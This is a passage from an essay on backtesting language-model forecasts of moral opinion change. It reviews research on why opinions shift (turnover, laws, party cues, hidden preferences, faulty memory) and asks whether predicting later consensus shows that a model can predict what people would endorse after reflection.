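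Other researchers dispute how stable personal culture is. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer panels that people do change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers' habit of asking whether people change instead of how much.

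The first method also misses any shift in which everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, because the constant a absorbs the shift and w doesn't reflect it. If 1% of adults changed their views permanently every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would move ten points in twenty years, more than the seven or so that a typical GSS attitude moves. So lasting change could be rare among individuals and still account for a good deal of the change in a society.

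None of this shows whether reflection changed people's views, because Kiley and Vaisey count any move to a new settled view as a change, whatever caused it. To learn the cause, researchers need something that affected some people and not others.

### Laws and court rulings

Massachusetts legalized same-sex marriage in 2004, and 34 other states and Washington, D.C., followed before the Supreme Court legalized it nationwide in June 2015. In *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (2019), Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues used these different dates to study how legalization affected antigay bias. They worked out the locations of about a million people who had taken bias tests on a website over twelve years, and compared the trend in bias in each state before and after legalization.

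Antigay bias was already falling or stable before states legalized same-sex marriage, and it fell about twice as fast after a state did so, according to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*. In the 15 states that had not legalized it themselves, bias rose just after the Supreme Court's ruling. Eric Hehman, the senior researcher, thinks the laws had some effect but that changing attitudes may also have led to the laws. States chose when to legalize, and some may have done so just as local opinion began to change faster. Also, different volunteers took the bias tests each year.

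Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed the same 1,063 people five times. The surveys ran from March 2015 until four weeks after the ruling, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* After the ruling, participants thought more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own opinions did not change.

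Before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck had also run an experiment with other participants, who read an invented expert opinion that a favorable ruling was either very likely or very unlikely. Those who expected a favorable ruling perceived more public support and expressed more support themselves. People may therefore adjust their answers when they have just read about a ruling but keep their old opinions in ordinary life. Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* mentions earlier research in which perceived norms changed attitudes over time, and four weeks may have been too short to see such a change.

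Two other explanations could help reconcile the results with those of Ofosu and colleagues. People may respond differently to a ruling from Washington than to a decision by their own state. The average could also stay level if some participants became more supportive while others reacted against the ruling. Kreitzer, Hamilton and Tolbert found that some people interviewed before and after Iowa's own court legalized same-sex marriage, in an unpopular decision, did change their views. They attribute this to pressure from new social norms, which would be a non-reflective cause.

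Paluck's research group later ran a similar study on abortion. After the draft ruling against abortion rights leaked in May 2022, the personal opinions of about 3,000 people again held steady. But they now thought that more Americans supported legal abortion, perhaps because they had seen the protests. In *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues also report that the ruling did not directly change personal opinions, based on a panel with 5,489 interviews before the leak, after it and after the final ruling. A forecaster who assumed that opinion follows court rulings would have been wrong about abortion.

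### Television and party labels

In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) studied what happened when cable television reached Indian villages. They interviewed the same people over three years and compared villages that gained cable with those that did not. Where cable arrived, people reported less acceptance of violence against wives and less preference for sons. In an earlier working paper, they estimated that some of the effects were equivalent to about five years of education, and argued that the villages had not already been changing in different ways before cable arrived.

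Viewers may have learned that families elsewhere lived differently and reconsidered their own customs, which would be at least partly reflective. Because the study relied on what people told interviewers, the reported change may also have come from viewers learning which answers sounded modern, which would not be reflective.

Experiments on party cues are easier to interpret. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students a generous or a strict welfare plan. Without a party label, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party backed the plan, they mostly followed their own party, whatever the plan contained. They also believed they had judged the plan on its merits, which suggests that what people say about their own reasons is unreliable.

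Party cues may have less effect outside the laboratory. In Kiley and Vaisey's panels, changes in people's party were more lasting than changes in their political views, which suggests that many picked a party to match their views. Gay rights may be an exception, since Kiley and Vaisey think the pattern there fits a theory that the public follows political leaders on prominent issues. The recent fall in Republican support for same-sex marriage could be another example of this, but no experiment has established that.

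### Concealed opinions and energy

A survey can also record a large change when nobody's private opinion has changed. Social pressure can lead people to misstate what they want, which the economist Timur Kuran calls *preference falsification*. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) explains how this can hide support for a cause until that support suddenly becomes public.

Suppose ten people all privately favor a reform. The first will say so regardless of what others do. The second and third will each speak up only once two others have, the fourth needs three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Only the first speaks, so a survey finds 10% support. If the second person becomes slightly braver and needs only one other, the second speaks, then the third, and so on until all ten have spoken and measured support reaches 100%. A forecaster could hardly have predicted this, because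 ordinary surveys don't measure how brave people are.

Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people hide their views. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half do the same with a list that adds the sensitive statement. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.6, about 50% agree with the sensitive statement. If 60% agree when asked directly, about ten percentage points of that agreement would be pretense. Some supporters of same-sex marriage may have hidden their views in 1988, and some opponents may have hidden theirs in 2022. Both would make the recorded change larger than the real one.

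The historian Ian Morris proposes a much slower cause in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), arguing that a society's values depend on how it obtains energy. Foragers mostly favored equality and tolerated much violence. Farming societies needed more organized labor and came to accept the rule of kings, masters and husbands. Societies that run on fossil fuels do better with open markets and educated workers of both sexes, so they favor equality again and dislike violence. In his account, societies with ill-suited values tended to lose out to rivals.

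If Morris is right, a forecaster could have predicted the decline of patriarchy from coal production. But his three energy systems give very few cases to test, and the theory is too coarse to explain why acceptance of same-sex relations began rising around 1991 rather than twenty years earlier. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who replies to Morris in the same book, distinguishes the values people hold from the values they ought to hold. Energy might explain why people hold certain values without establishing whether they ought to hold them.

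### Why the causes overlap

Most of these causes can also give people information that a reflective person would want. Before 2004, opponents predicted that same-sex marriage would harm other marriages and children. Once Massachusetts allowed it, people could compare those predictions with what happened there. Anyone who changed their mind on that basis was responding to evidence, although a law had made it available. A friend who comes out or a television drama about another family can also correct a false picture of how other people live.

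Economic changes can also give people reasons to change their views. If machines do most of the heavy work, an argument for keeping women out of certain jobs no longer applies, and a thoughtful person would take that into account. Even adopting a party's position can be sensible for someone who has little time and trusts the party's judgment.

Conversely, people may hear an excellent argument and accept it only because the speaker is popular. A tester therefore learns little from the type of cause alone and has to find out whether people responded to the reasons it gave them.

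### Evidence that people reflected

One test is whether balanced information and discussion move people in the same direction as the later change in public opinion. Researchers could give a random group the best case for each side and several days to discuss it, while a control group gets neither. Suppose 40% of the control group and 52% of the informed group support a reform, and twenty years later 60% of the public does. Information and discussion then account for at most 12 of the 20 points, since the public may have reached 60% by another route. The political scientist James Fishkin has organized events like this, called deliberative polls, since the 1990s, so backtests can use some past results, but researchers can't run a new poll on the public of 1988.

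Another test is whether a new opinion survives a challenge. Weeks after people have changed their minds, researchers can show them the strongest objections or tell them that their party takes the other side. About half of all switches on a yes-or-no question would persist by chance, as in the abortion example, so the share that survives has to be well above half. Dogmatic people are also hard to sway, but reflective people should be swayed more by a good objection than by a bad one. Researchers can check this by using both.

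Reasons should also come before the change they cause. In a panel survey, interviewers could ask in the first round whether people think the children of gay couples do as well as other children, and ask about same-sex marriage in every round. Among people who began as opponents, those who thought the children did as well should be more likely to become supporters later. If people adopt the belief only after switching sides, it is probably a justification. Argument advantage offers similar evidence for whole issues, but the ratings used to measure it came after most of the change.

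A change that passed all three tests would be good evidence of reflection. Most historical cases have no data for any of them.

### Labelling the cases before scoring

The tester should record the likely causes of each change before seeing how well the forecaster did. Otherwise the tester could easily label the changes the forecaster predicted correctly as reflective and the rest as accidental.

| Change | Evidence about the cause | Label |
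|---|---|---|
| More acceptance of same-sex relations, US, 2002–2018 | 21.0 points within cohorts, 8.2 from replacement; bias fell faster after states legalized marriage | Mixed: law, turnover, possibly contact |
| More support for legal marijuana, US, 2006–2014 | Few individuals changed for good | Mainly turnover |
| Less acceptance of wife beating, rural India | Fell where cable television arrived | Media; reflection unclear |
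| Less Republican support for same-sex marriage, 2022–2026 | Fell while conservative leaders campaigned against diversity programs | Party cue suspected |

At least two people should label each case independently, and they must be allowed to answer "unknown". People who welcome a change are likely to attribute it to reflection, so the labellers should hold different political views. Hiding the direction of change where possible also helps, for example by giving labellers only the cohort figures and the results of experiments on "position A".

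The tester then calculates the skill score separately for each label. In this invented example, the forecaster looks good overall.

| Change (invented) | Main cause | Forecaster's error | "No change" error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Turnover | 4 | 20 |
| B | Turnover | 3 | 16 |
| C | Law | 5 | 24 |
| D | Party cue | 6 | 14 |
| E | Evidence and argument | 11 | 12 |
| F | Evidence and argument | 10 | 10 |

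The forecaster's errors total 39 points, compared with 96 for a forecast of "no change", which gives a skill of 0.59. The skill is 0.76 on the first four changes but only 0.05 on the two with evidence of reflection. The forecaster was therefore good at predicting the effects of turnover and politics but had almost no skill where people had responded to reasons.

The tester can count a case with mixed causes partly under each label, using the cohort decomposition to estimate the share due to turnover, and then vary the shares to see whether the result changes. Having too few independent cases is a harder problem. If forty related questions amount to about three independent ones, dividing them among three labels leaves roughly one for each, so scoring reflective changes separately would require many more countries and periods.

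## Asking people who changed their minds whether they endorse the change

Working out causes from survey figures is slow. Many of the people whose opinions changed are still alive, so a tester could instead ask them what changed their minds and whether, looking back, they approve of the change. If most former opponents of same-sex marriage said they had thought it over and were glad to have changed, their answers might suggest that they would have endorsed the later consensus on reflection.

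In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that the better of two pleasures is the one that people with experience of both prefer. By the same reasoning, people who have changed their minds seem qualified to judge between their old and new opinions, since they have held both. But they can compare the two only if they remember what they used to think and why they stopped, and people often remember this poorly.

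### Many people don't notice that they changed

The tester first has to find people who changed their minds, and asking people whether they have changed doesn't work well. *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?* (Lowenthal and Loewenstein, 2001) cites a study by Niemi, Katz and Newman in which a panel of Americans stated their party in 1972 and again in 1976. About 22% gave a different answer the second time, but 91% of them said they had not changed. Among those who had stayed the same, 96% correctly said so.

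Out of 1,000 people, about 20 of the 220 switchers would report a switch, and so would about 31 of the 780 who had not switched. A tester who interviewed everyone reporting a switch would get about 51 people, most of whom had not switched, and would miss about 200 who had.

Lowenthal and Loewenstein found something similar over only two months. They phoned Pennsylvania voters in August 1996 and reached 163 of them again in October. The voters rated their support for welfare reform, the importance of the environment, and the presidential candidates Bill Clinton and Bob Dole, each from 0 to 100. In August they also estimated the chance that each rating would move by at least ten points, and in October they said whether their position had changed.

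| Subject | Expected to change | Changed by ten points or more | Said they had changed | Said so, among those who had | Said so, among those who had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare reform | 30% | 55% | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Environment | 18% | 47% | 13% | 15% | 11% |
| Clinton | 28% | 53% | 25% | 27% | 22% |
| Dole | 33% | 47% | 27% | 25% | 29% |

People whose ratings had changed were hardly more likely to report a change than people whose ratings had not, and on two of the subjects they were less likely to. Using these reports to find people who had changed their minds would have worked about as well as picking people at random.

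Ten points is a low threshold, though, because someone can go from 80 to 70 without feeling any different. Only 3% to 12% of voters crossed the midpoint of a scale. Lowenthal and Loewenstein accept that some of the movement may be measurement error, in which case the voters who denied changing were right. A person who went from condemning same-sex marriage to supporting it has moved much further and should notice the change more easily. But most of the party switchers didn't notice the change, even though they had also given a plainly different answer.

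### Remembering the old opinion as the new one

In an experiment, researchers can change people's opinions themselves and then test what those people remember. PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes* describes a 1973 experiment in which George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on social issues, including busing, the policy of sending children to schools outside their neighborhood to reduce racial segregation. A week or two later, students who agreed with one another about busing met in groups to discuss it. Each group included a student whom the researchers had coached to argue the other side, and the rest moved a long way towards that student's position.

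Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original answers, and warned that they would check. Students in a control group, who had not had the discussion, remembered accurately. Former opponents of busing remembered being much more favorable to it than they had been, and former supporters, on average, remembered opposing it. According to a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, none of the students said that the discussion had changed their position. If an interviewer had asked these students whether they endorsed their change of mind, they would not have known what change the interviewer meant.

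Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had found the same kind of error in 1970. They had college students write essays against their own view of how much control students should have over the courses a university offers. Many came to agree more with what they had written, and they remembered their earlier opinions as being about the same as their new ones. Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams reported a similar result in 2018 for beliefs about whether spanking works as discipline for children. Students who read an article that contradicted their belief tended to shift towards the article, then remembered their old belief as closer to the new one than it had been.

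These experiments lasted from an hour to a few weeks, and most people care less about course requirements than about their moral convictions. For longer periods, the best evidence comes from a panel study that M. Kent Jennings began in 1965 with 1,669 high school seniors and many of their parents. Gregory Markus (1986) compared participants' 1973 answers on subjects such as welfare spending and equality for women with their 1982 recollections of those answers. Their views had been fairly stable, but less stable than they believed. On most issues, their recollections followed their 1982 answers more closely than they followed their actual 1973 answers.

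### Memory as a calculation from the present

The psychologist Michael Ross explained these errors in 1989. In his account, people asked about an old opinion mostly don't retrieve it. They start from what they think now and adjust for how much they suppose they have changed:

remembered opinion = present opinion − assumed change

Suppose a man rated same-sex relations 3 out of 10 in 1990 and rates them 8 today. His memory of the 1990 rating will depend on today's rating and how much he assumes he has changed, not on the 3 he actually gave. He will remember an 8 if he assumes his values have always been the same, or a 1 if he assumes everyone his age used to be bigoted and has since improved by seven points.

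People usually assume that they have changed little, so they underestimate how much they have changed. But the common belief that people grow more conservative with age leads them to overestimate it. In Markus's data, parents thought their political views had changed more than their children thought theirs had, although the two generations did not differ significantly in how much their views had actually changed.

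People who believe they have improved can also overestimate how much they changed. In 1984 Ross and Michael Conway studied students who took a study skills course that did not improve their grades. Afterwards the students remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, while students on the waiting list did not show this bias. Someone who sees a new moral opinion as personal growth may likewise remember being more prejudiced than they were, which would make the change look larger and more welcome.

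Careful interviewing can correct only some of this. Schwarz (2007) discusses techniques such as the event history calendar, in which people fill in the dated events of their lives to help them remember, and concludes that the limits of memory restrict how much such methods can help. He suggests instead asking people about things they can report on, such as their current behavior.

### Mistakes about how society changed

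A tester might instead ask people whether the change in society as a whole was for the better. Their answers would depend on what they believe other people used to think, and the usual error there is in the opposite direction. In *Widespread Misperceptions of Long-Term Attitude Change* (2022), Adam Mastroianni and Jason Dana asked Americans how public opinion had changed on about fifty questions, then compared the answers with old polls. On most questions, people overestimated the change, largely because they thought the public had once been more conservative than it was.

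People tend to underestimate how much their own views have changed and overestimate how much everyone else's have. Someone who changed their mind may sincerely remember being ahead of the public when they were behind it. People may even approve of changes that didn't happen. Pew found no more support for legal abortion in 2026 than in 1995, but an interviewer who asked whether its growing acceptance over that period had been a good thing would still get plenty of answers.

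People who disapprove of a change can be mistaken too. In *The Illusion of Moral Decline* (2023), Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert found that people in at least 60 countries mistakenly believe that others have become less moral, and that people have believed this for at least 70 years. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that the present looks bad because people hear mostly about bad behavior, and that the past looks good because unpleasant memories lose their force faster than pleasant ones. As this explanation predicts, the perceived decline shrinks, disappears or reverses when people judge those they know well or a time before they were born.

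This illusion is about how decently people behave, not which acts they think are wrong. But a respondent could easily confuse the two and regret wider acceptance of divorce because they associate it with a loss of kindness that surveys don't show.

### Converts to bad ideas approve of them too

The problem would remain even if people remembered their old opinions perfectly. Believing something means thinking it true, so people who have changed their minds will usually regard the change as an improvement, however it came about.

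A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 60% chance that a change came from reflection. If it did, 95% of converts would approve of it, and if it came from propaganda, 90% would. After hearing a convert approve, the tester should put the chance of reflection at

(0.60 × 0.95) ÷ (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.90) = 0.61.

The interview has raised the probability by one percentage point. Interviewing a thousand converts won't help much either, unless the tester knows the two approval rates precisely enough to tell 95% from 90%.

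Many people have approved of terrible changes in their own views. In 1934 the American sociologist Theodore Abel offered prizes for the best life stories by supporters of Hitler, and more than 600 people sent one in. Many described with pride how they had come to the movement from other beliefs. The contest attracted enthusiasts, and criticizing the regime was dangerous, so the essays don't show what a typical party member thought. But they do show that converts can approve of such a change in detail and with apparent sincerity. Germans who later rejected Nazism presumably approved of that change too, so a tester relying on approval would have endorsed both conversions.

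In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone who has the chance to become a vampire. Their friends who have already become vampires all say they love it and would never go back. The friends may be right about how it feels to them, but becoming vampires also changed what they care about.

People can defend moral opinions they never held. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey on moral questions and used a magic trick to reverse the wording of two statements after people had rated them. When asked to explain their answers, 69% failed to notice at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. A good explanation for an opinion is therefore weak evidence that the person reached it through that reasoning.

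### Using records instead of memories

A better study begins before anyone has changed their mind. Interviewers ask a panel of people for their opinions, record their reasons verbatim, and repeat the interviews every few years. The tester can then use the records to identify who changed their mind, and should keep only those who give the new answer at least twice, since many one-time switches are noise.

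The tester can also show people who changed their minds what they used to say. A woman who wrote in 2026 that assisted suicide would put pressure on the disabled, and who supports it in 2036, could read her old answer and say whether she now thinks the danger wasn't real, or was real but outweighed. That question is harder to answer than whether she approves of the change. If she can't say what was wrong with her old argument, she may have forgotten it. Independent readers could judge her reply without being told which way she had moved.

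The interviewer should record the respondent's present opinion before showing her the old one, because the reminder might change it. Greenwald (1975) compares two theories that predict opposite effects. According to dissonance theory, people change their attitudes to reduce the discomfort of inconsistency, so reminding them of their initial attitude after they have acted against it should increase the change. According to self-perception theory, people infer their attitudes from their own behavior when they have little else to go on, so the reminder should reduce the change. A control group that sees no reminder would show whether the reminder affects later answers.

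### Asking the earlier self in advance

The records can also include people's views on how they might change. At the first interview, the tester describes several influences and asks each person which ones they would accept as a good way to change their mind. Years later, the tester counts a change as endorsed only if the person had accepted beforehand the kind of influence that caused it. The table shows an invented panel in which 200 people came to support a reform.

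| Influence that changed their minds | Converts | Approve of the change now | Had accepted this influence beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what the reform did elsewhere | 70 | 67 | 63 |
| Meeting people whom it affects | 50 | 48 | 35 |
| A party leader switching sides | 60 | 57 | 9 |
| Friends shunning its opponents | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 190 | 108 |

Whatever the influence, between 90% and 96% of people approve of the change afterwards, so their approval can't distinguish learning from social pressure. Acceptance beforehand varies much more by influence, from 90% to 5%. By the stricter measure, 54% of the converts endorse the change, rather than 95%.

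The first column is hard to fill in because people's accounts of what changed their minds are unreliable. The tester could give a random half of the panel the information about other places, but that would show only how many people it persuaded, not which ones. People may also not take the advance question seriously. Most of the Pennsylvania voters expected their ratings to stay the same for two months, even though the interviewers had reminded them that people sometimes change their opinions. Asking about a change of mind that has already happened would probably work better than asking whether one is likely.

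The earlier self's judgment should not always be decisive either. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his future estates to the peasants. Fearing that age and wealth will corrupt him, he signs a document giving away the land and asks his wife never to release him from it, whatever he says later. Most readers sympathize with him because his ideals are generous. But a slaveholder in 1780 might have refused in advance to be influenced by anything an enslaved person said, which would have excluded some of the most relevant testimony. The tester should therefore record what people refuse to hear as well as what they accept, and report separately any change that depended on information they had refused.

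## What forecasting success shows about idealized endorsement

A language model that passes a clean backtest can evidently predict later consensus. This doesn't establish that it can also predict what people would endorse after informed reflection, which is what its developers would like to conclude.

### The inference in numbers

For yes-or-no issues, a tester can work out how much the first skill implies about the second. Let a be the probability that the forecaster is right about the later consensus, and q the probability that the later consensus matches idealized endorsement. The forecaster can be right about endorsement in two ways. It may predict history correctly on an issue where history matches endorsement. Or it may get history wrong on an issue where history went against endorsement, in which case the two errors cancel because there are only two possible answers. If the forecaster's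 errors are independent of whether history matches endorsement, then

accuracy on endorsement = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

| q | a = 0.7 | a = 0.9 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

A forecaster who is right about history 90% of the time is therefore right about endorsement 82% of the time if q is 0.9, but only 58% of the time if q is 0.6. A perfect forecaster of history is right about endorsement with probability q. If q is below 0.5, getting better at predicting history makes the forecaster worse at predicting endorsement.

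The independence assumption also matters. Suppose history matches endorsement on 60 of 100 issues, and a forecaster gets history wrong on 10. The forecaster's predictions match endorsement on 50 issues if all ten errors fall among those 60, and on 70 if they all fall among the other 40. A forecaster who predicts generational turnover well but has little skill where people respond to reasons would probably be nearer 50.

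A backtest measures a, but it can't measure q, because no survey recorded what people would have thought after reflection. Adding more issues or countries improves the estimate of a but not of q. Any estimate of q has to come from an argument about how moral change works.

### Reasons to expect a match

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) describes how a society could approach something like idealized endorsement even if few of its members reflect. He defines the morally right arrangement as the one people would rationally approve of if they had full and vivid information and gave equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. A society that neglects a group's interests builds up a potential for unrest. The group may stay quiet for a long time because its members are scattered, frightened or brought up to expect nothing better. When repression weakens or the group gains resources, it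 and its allies push for more recognition, which moves the society's norms closer to the standard. Railton's examples include revolts against feudal estates and campaigns for the vote, religious freedom and collective bargaining.

He claims only an uneven trend, and only for groups that can mobilize to some degree. He points out that plantation slavery in the Americas began late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. He expects norms to come closest to the standard where almost everyone can harm others and has similar interests at stake, as with theft, assault and broken promises. He expects less progress where one side has far more power, as with slavery, caste and the position of women. Children, future generations and caged hens can't mobilize at all, so they depend on people identifying with them.

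If Railton is right, q varies by issue, and it is probably lower for the contested issues that make up a backtest than for rules against theft, which hardly anyone disputes. His standard also counts all interests equally, which idealized endorsement doesn't require. A fully informed factory owner in 1850 might still have put his own profits first.

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, makes the bolder claim that societies have become more liberal because liberal values are objectively correct. By "liberal" he means recognizing people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. He argues that the change is not a random walk, since attitudes to slavery, war, torture, women's suffrage and other issues have all moved in ways that fit one coherent outlook, for centuries and in nearly every society.

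Huemer's explanation relies on reformers, people who are slightly less biased than their neighbors and notice some, though seldom all, of their society's moral errors. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration in 1689 but refused to extend it to atheists. Reformers tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions, so they shift opinion a little, and the next generation of reformers starts from there. On this account, the abolition of slavery was predictable because slavery is seriously unjust, moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and people tend to abolish what they generally regard as seriously unjust.

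That would make moral insight useful for forecasting, but it wouldn't make q close to 1, because Huemer's argument is about moral truth and q is about what particular people would endorse. Suppose the later consensus is correct on 80% of issues, and people's reflective views are independently correct on 80%. The two then match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of issues.

Huemer's evidence is also more selective than he suggests. He finds it hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal, but recent surveys contain several, including affairs, the beating of children and equal rights for immigrants. He counts adultery as a liberal success because it was once grounds for execution and is now grounds for divorce. That is fair over centuries, but not over the decades that a backtest covers. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, accepts that values appear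 to have become more liberal worldwide, but argues that this shift is easier to explain if there are no mind-independent moral truths.

The success of argument-based forecasts is another reason to expect later consensus to match idealized endorsement. If positions gain ground because more people accept the arguments for them, that consensus partly reflects people weighing reasons. However, the forecasts that Strimling's group registered for 2021 were only as accurate as a trend line, and argument advantage measures how many people a kind of argument can persuade, not whether the argument is sound.

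### Reasons to doubt it

Most people's confidence that q is high comes from looking back and finding that opinion improved. But as Schwitzgebel's skeptic would object, they are judging by present values. Using those values as the answer key would give a q close to 1 for almost any society that tried it. (Approval from people who changed their own minds has a similar weakness.)

The people surveyed also change. A forecast made in 1988 is about what the adults of 1988 would endorse on reflection, but everyone under about 52 in the 2022 survey was then a child or not yet born. These younger people grew up with different friends, schools and laws, so even perfect reflection might have led them to different views. Their approval is evidence about their own values, and is evidence about their grandparents' values only if both generations would have reached the same views from different starting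 points.

Circumstances also change what a reasonable person would endorse. A town with no secure prison has a reason to execute murderers that a modern state lacks. If its people would have kept the death penalty after careful reflection, and their descendants abolished it after building prisons, a tester who compared the two views would record a mismatch even though neither group was necessarily mistaken.

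### British abolition as a test case

The largest doubt about q is that accidents and power may decide which side wins. British abolition is the case scholars have argued about most. Campaigners founded a society against the slave trade in 1787. Parliament ended Britain's part in the trade in 1807 and passed an act in 1833 to free the enslaved people of most of the empire.

*Moral Capital* (2006), by the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, traces the British movement against the slave trade to the crisis over Britain's American colonies. Brown doesn't think people lacked the moral insight earlier. As he explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, many who learned about the slave trade were horrified but did nothing, much as people today hear about factory farming and go on eating meat. The quarrel with the colonies made slavery politically useful. American patriots blamed British slave merchants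 and the British blamed American planters, so both sides admitted that there was something to be blamed for. The trade was near its height at the time, so its decline doesn't explain the campaign against it.

It is less clear how unlikely abolition was. Brown told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, that the changes of the 19th century were "very unlikely" given the world of the 18th. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he denies that today's consensus against slavery was inevitable, but says he is not calling it unlikely. He accepts that nobody can prove such a claim either way.

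The philosopher William MacAskill draws on Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to HistPhil (2023), he uses the abolition campaign to illustrate what collective moral action can achieve. *Reclaiming Moral Capital* reports his more careful statement that abolition was "at least arguably" significantly contingent. In its summary of the interview, 80,000 Hours gives one argument for this view: a lasting campaign to ban slavery got going only once in history, whereas one would expect several if abolition had been inevitable. But industrialization also began only once, so if it caused the campaign, one would expect only one. And after Britain began suppressing the trade elsewhere, nobody could observe whether other countries would have started their own movements.

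Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) gives the best-known economic explanation of abolition. It argues that slavery helped finance British industry and that industrialists turned against it once it no longer served their interests. From the 1960s, economic historians checked the figures, and many concluded that British slavery would have kept growing if Parliament had not intervened. Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. He still thinks the connection with industrialization needs more research, and grants that slavery had become less profitable in some colonies, such as Barbados.

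Another contrary view comes from intellectual history, and Brown now gives it more weight than he did when he wrote his book. A traditional defense of slavery held that the enslaved were captives from a just war whose captors had spared their lives. In the mid-18th century, people came to see this as a convenient fiction. They also began to value strong feeling as a response to suffering. The first change looks a good deal like reflection, since people noticed that a justification was false.

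Brown's account also weakens two of Huemer's three reasons. Huemer charts the dates of abolition in 49 countries as evidence of convergence, but Brown argues that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or pressure. If so, the 49 dates amount to far fewer independent cases, perhaps only one. Huemer also thinks it would be a great coincidence for so many issues to move in the same direction unless liberal values were correct. Brown suggests instead that some reforms helped bring about others. Campaigners for women's rights learned from the antislavery movement, and the American civil rights movement later made gay rights more likely. He suspects that concern about cruelty was itself partly a result of the antislavery campaign, since opposition to whipping slaves helped turn people against flogging in the Royal Navy.

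A forecaster can score well on a single event despite badly misjudging how likely it was. Suppose that in 1750 abolition within a century had a 30% chance, and that informed, reflective Britons would have condemned slavery. If abolition happens, a forecaster who said 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49, while one who said 95%, because slavery is wrong and people will see it, gets 0.0025, where lower is better. The second forecaster is right about what reflective Britons would endorse but greatly overestimates the chance that abolition would follow. Over many similar cases, the first would average 0.21 and the second 0.63, but British abolition provides only one case to score.

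The case also raises the question of whose reflection counts. Enslaved people in the British colonies resisted slavery from the start. A tester who includes them in the population doesn't need a theory of moral progress to explain their opposition. Brown notes that abolitionists seldom asked enslaved people what they wanted, and that nearly all abolitionists expected them to keep working after they were freed. The consensus of 1833 therefore fell well short of what enslaved people would have endorsed.

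### What a failed forecast shows

Conversely, a model can fail a backtest and still be good at predicting idealized endorsement, which is what its developers want. Suppose a model always predicted idealized endorsement correctly and gave those answers as its forecasts. It would be right about history with probability q, so if q is 0.6, it would get 60% of issues right. The rule "opinion becomes more liberal" would easily beat it, since that rule was right for about 80% of the GSS attitudes that moved.

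But any failed forecaster can use this excuse. How easily a backtest can check it depends on q, the chance that history matches endorsement. If q is 0.9, a model that is right about endorsement 90% of the time will be right about history 82% of the time, and about 13 independent issues give a tester an 80% chance of distinguishing it from guessing at the usual 5% significance level. If q is 0.6, the same model will be right about history only 58% of the time, and the tester needs about 240 issues. Forty issues in ten loosely connected countries may amount to only 17 independent ones, which would be too few to support or refute the claim if q is 0.6.

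Some forecasting failures are stronger evidence than others that a model would also be wrong about idealized endorsement. A model that misjudges what people believed at the forecast date has the wrong starting point for predicting either history or reflection. Failure is also a bad sign in cases that independent labellers had marked as responses to evidence and argument, because later opinion is most likely to match endorsement there. A wrong forecast could be excused afterwards as a prediction of what people would think after reflection, so the tester should ask the model from the outset both what people will think and what they would think after reflection. If the model gives the same answer to both on every issue, its wrong forecasts can't be excused in this way.

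### Tests that separate the two skills

To find out whether a model is predicting the outcome of deliberation or later public opinion, a tester could look for old deliberative polls in which discussion moved people one way and the public later moved the other. Issues on which both moved the same way can't show which one the model is predicting. In the invented results below, each figure is the percentage in favor, and two models estimate what people would conclude after reflection.

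| Issue | Before | After deliberation | Public 15 years later | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for prisoners | 40 | 54 | 56 | 55 | 53 |
| More foreign aid | 35 | 50 | 48 | 49 | 51 |
| Ban on hen cages | 45 | 60 | 34 | 37 | 58 |
| Longer prison sentences | 62 | 48 | 70 | 68 | 50 |

On the first two issues, each model's errors against the deliberated result total two points, a skill of 0.93 relative to the opinion before deliberation. On all four, Model A's errors total 45 points and Model B's total 6, for skills of 0.22 and 0.90. Model A was predicting how opinion would change over time, even though the tester had asked how it would change with reflection.

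A deliberative poll's few days of discussion are a modest substitute for full information and long reflection, and the organizers' choice of speakers and briefing papers can influence the result. Results from old polls may also be in a modern model's training data. A tester can avoid that problem by asking the model to predict a poll that hasn't taken place yet. The result is available within weeks, and the people who deliberate are the people whose endorsement is in question. For developers who care about endorsement, predicting upcoming polls is probably a better use of money than another historical backtest.

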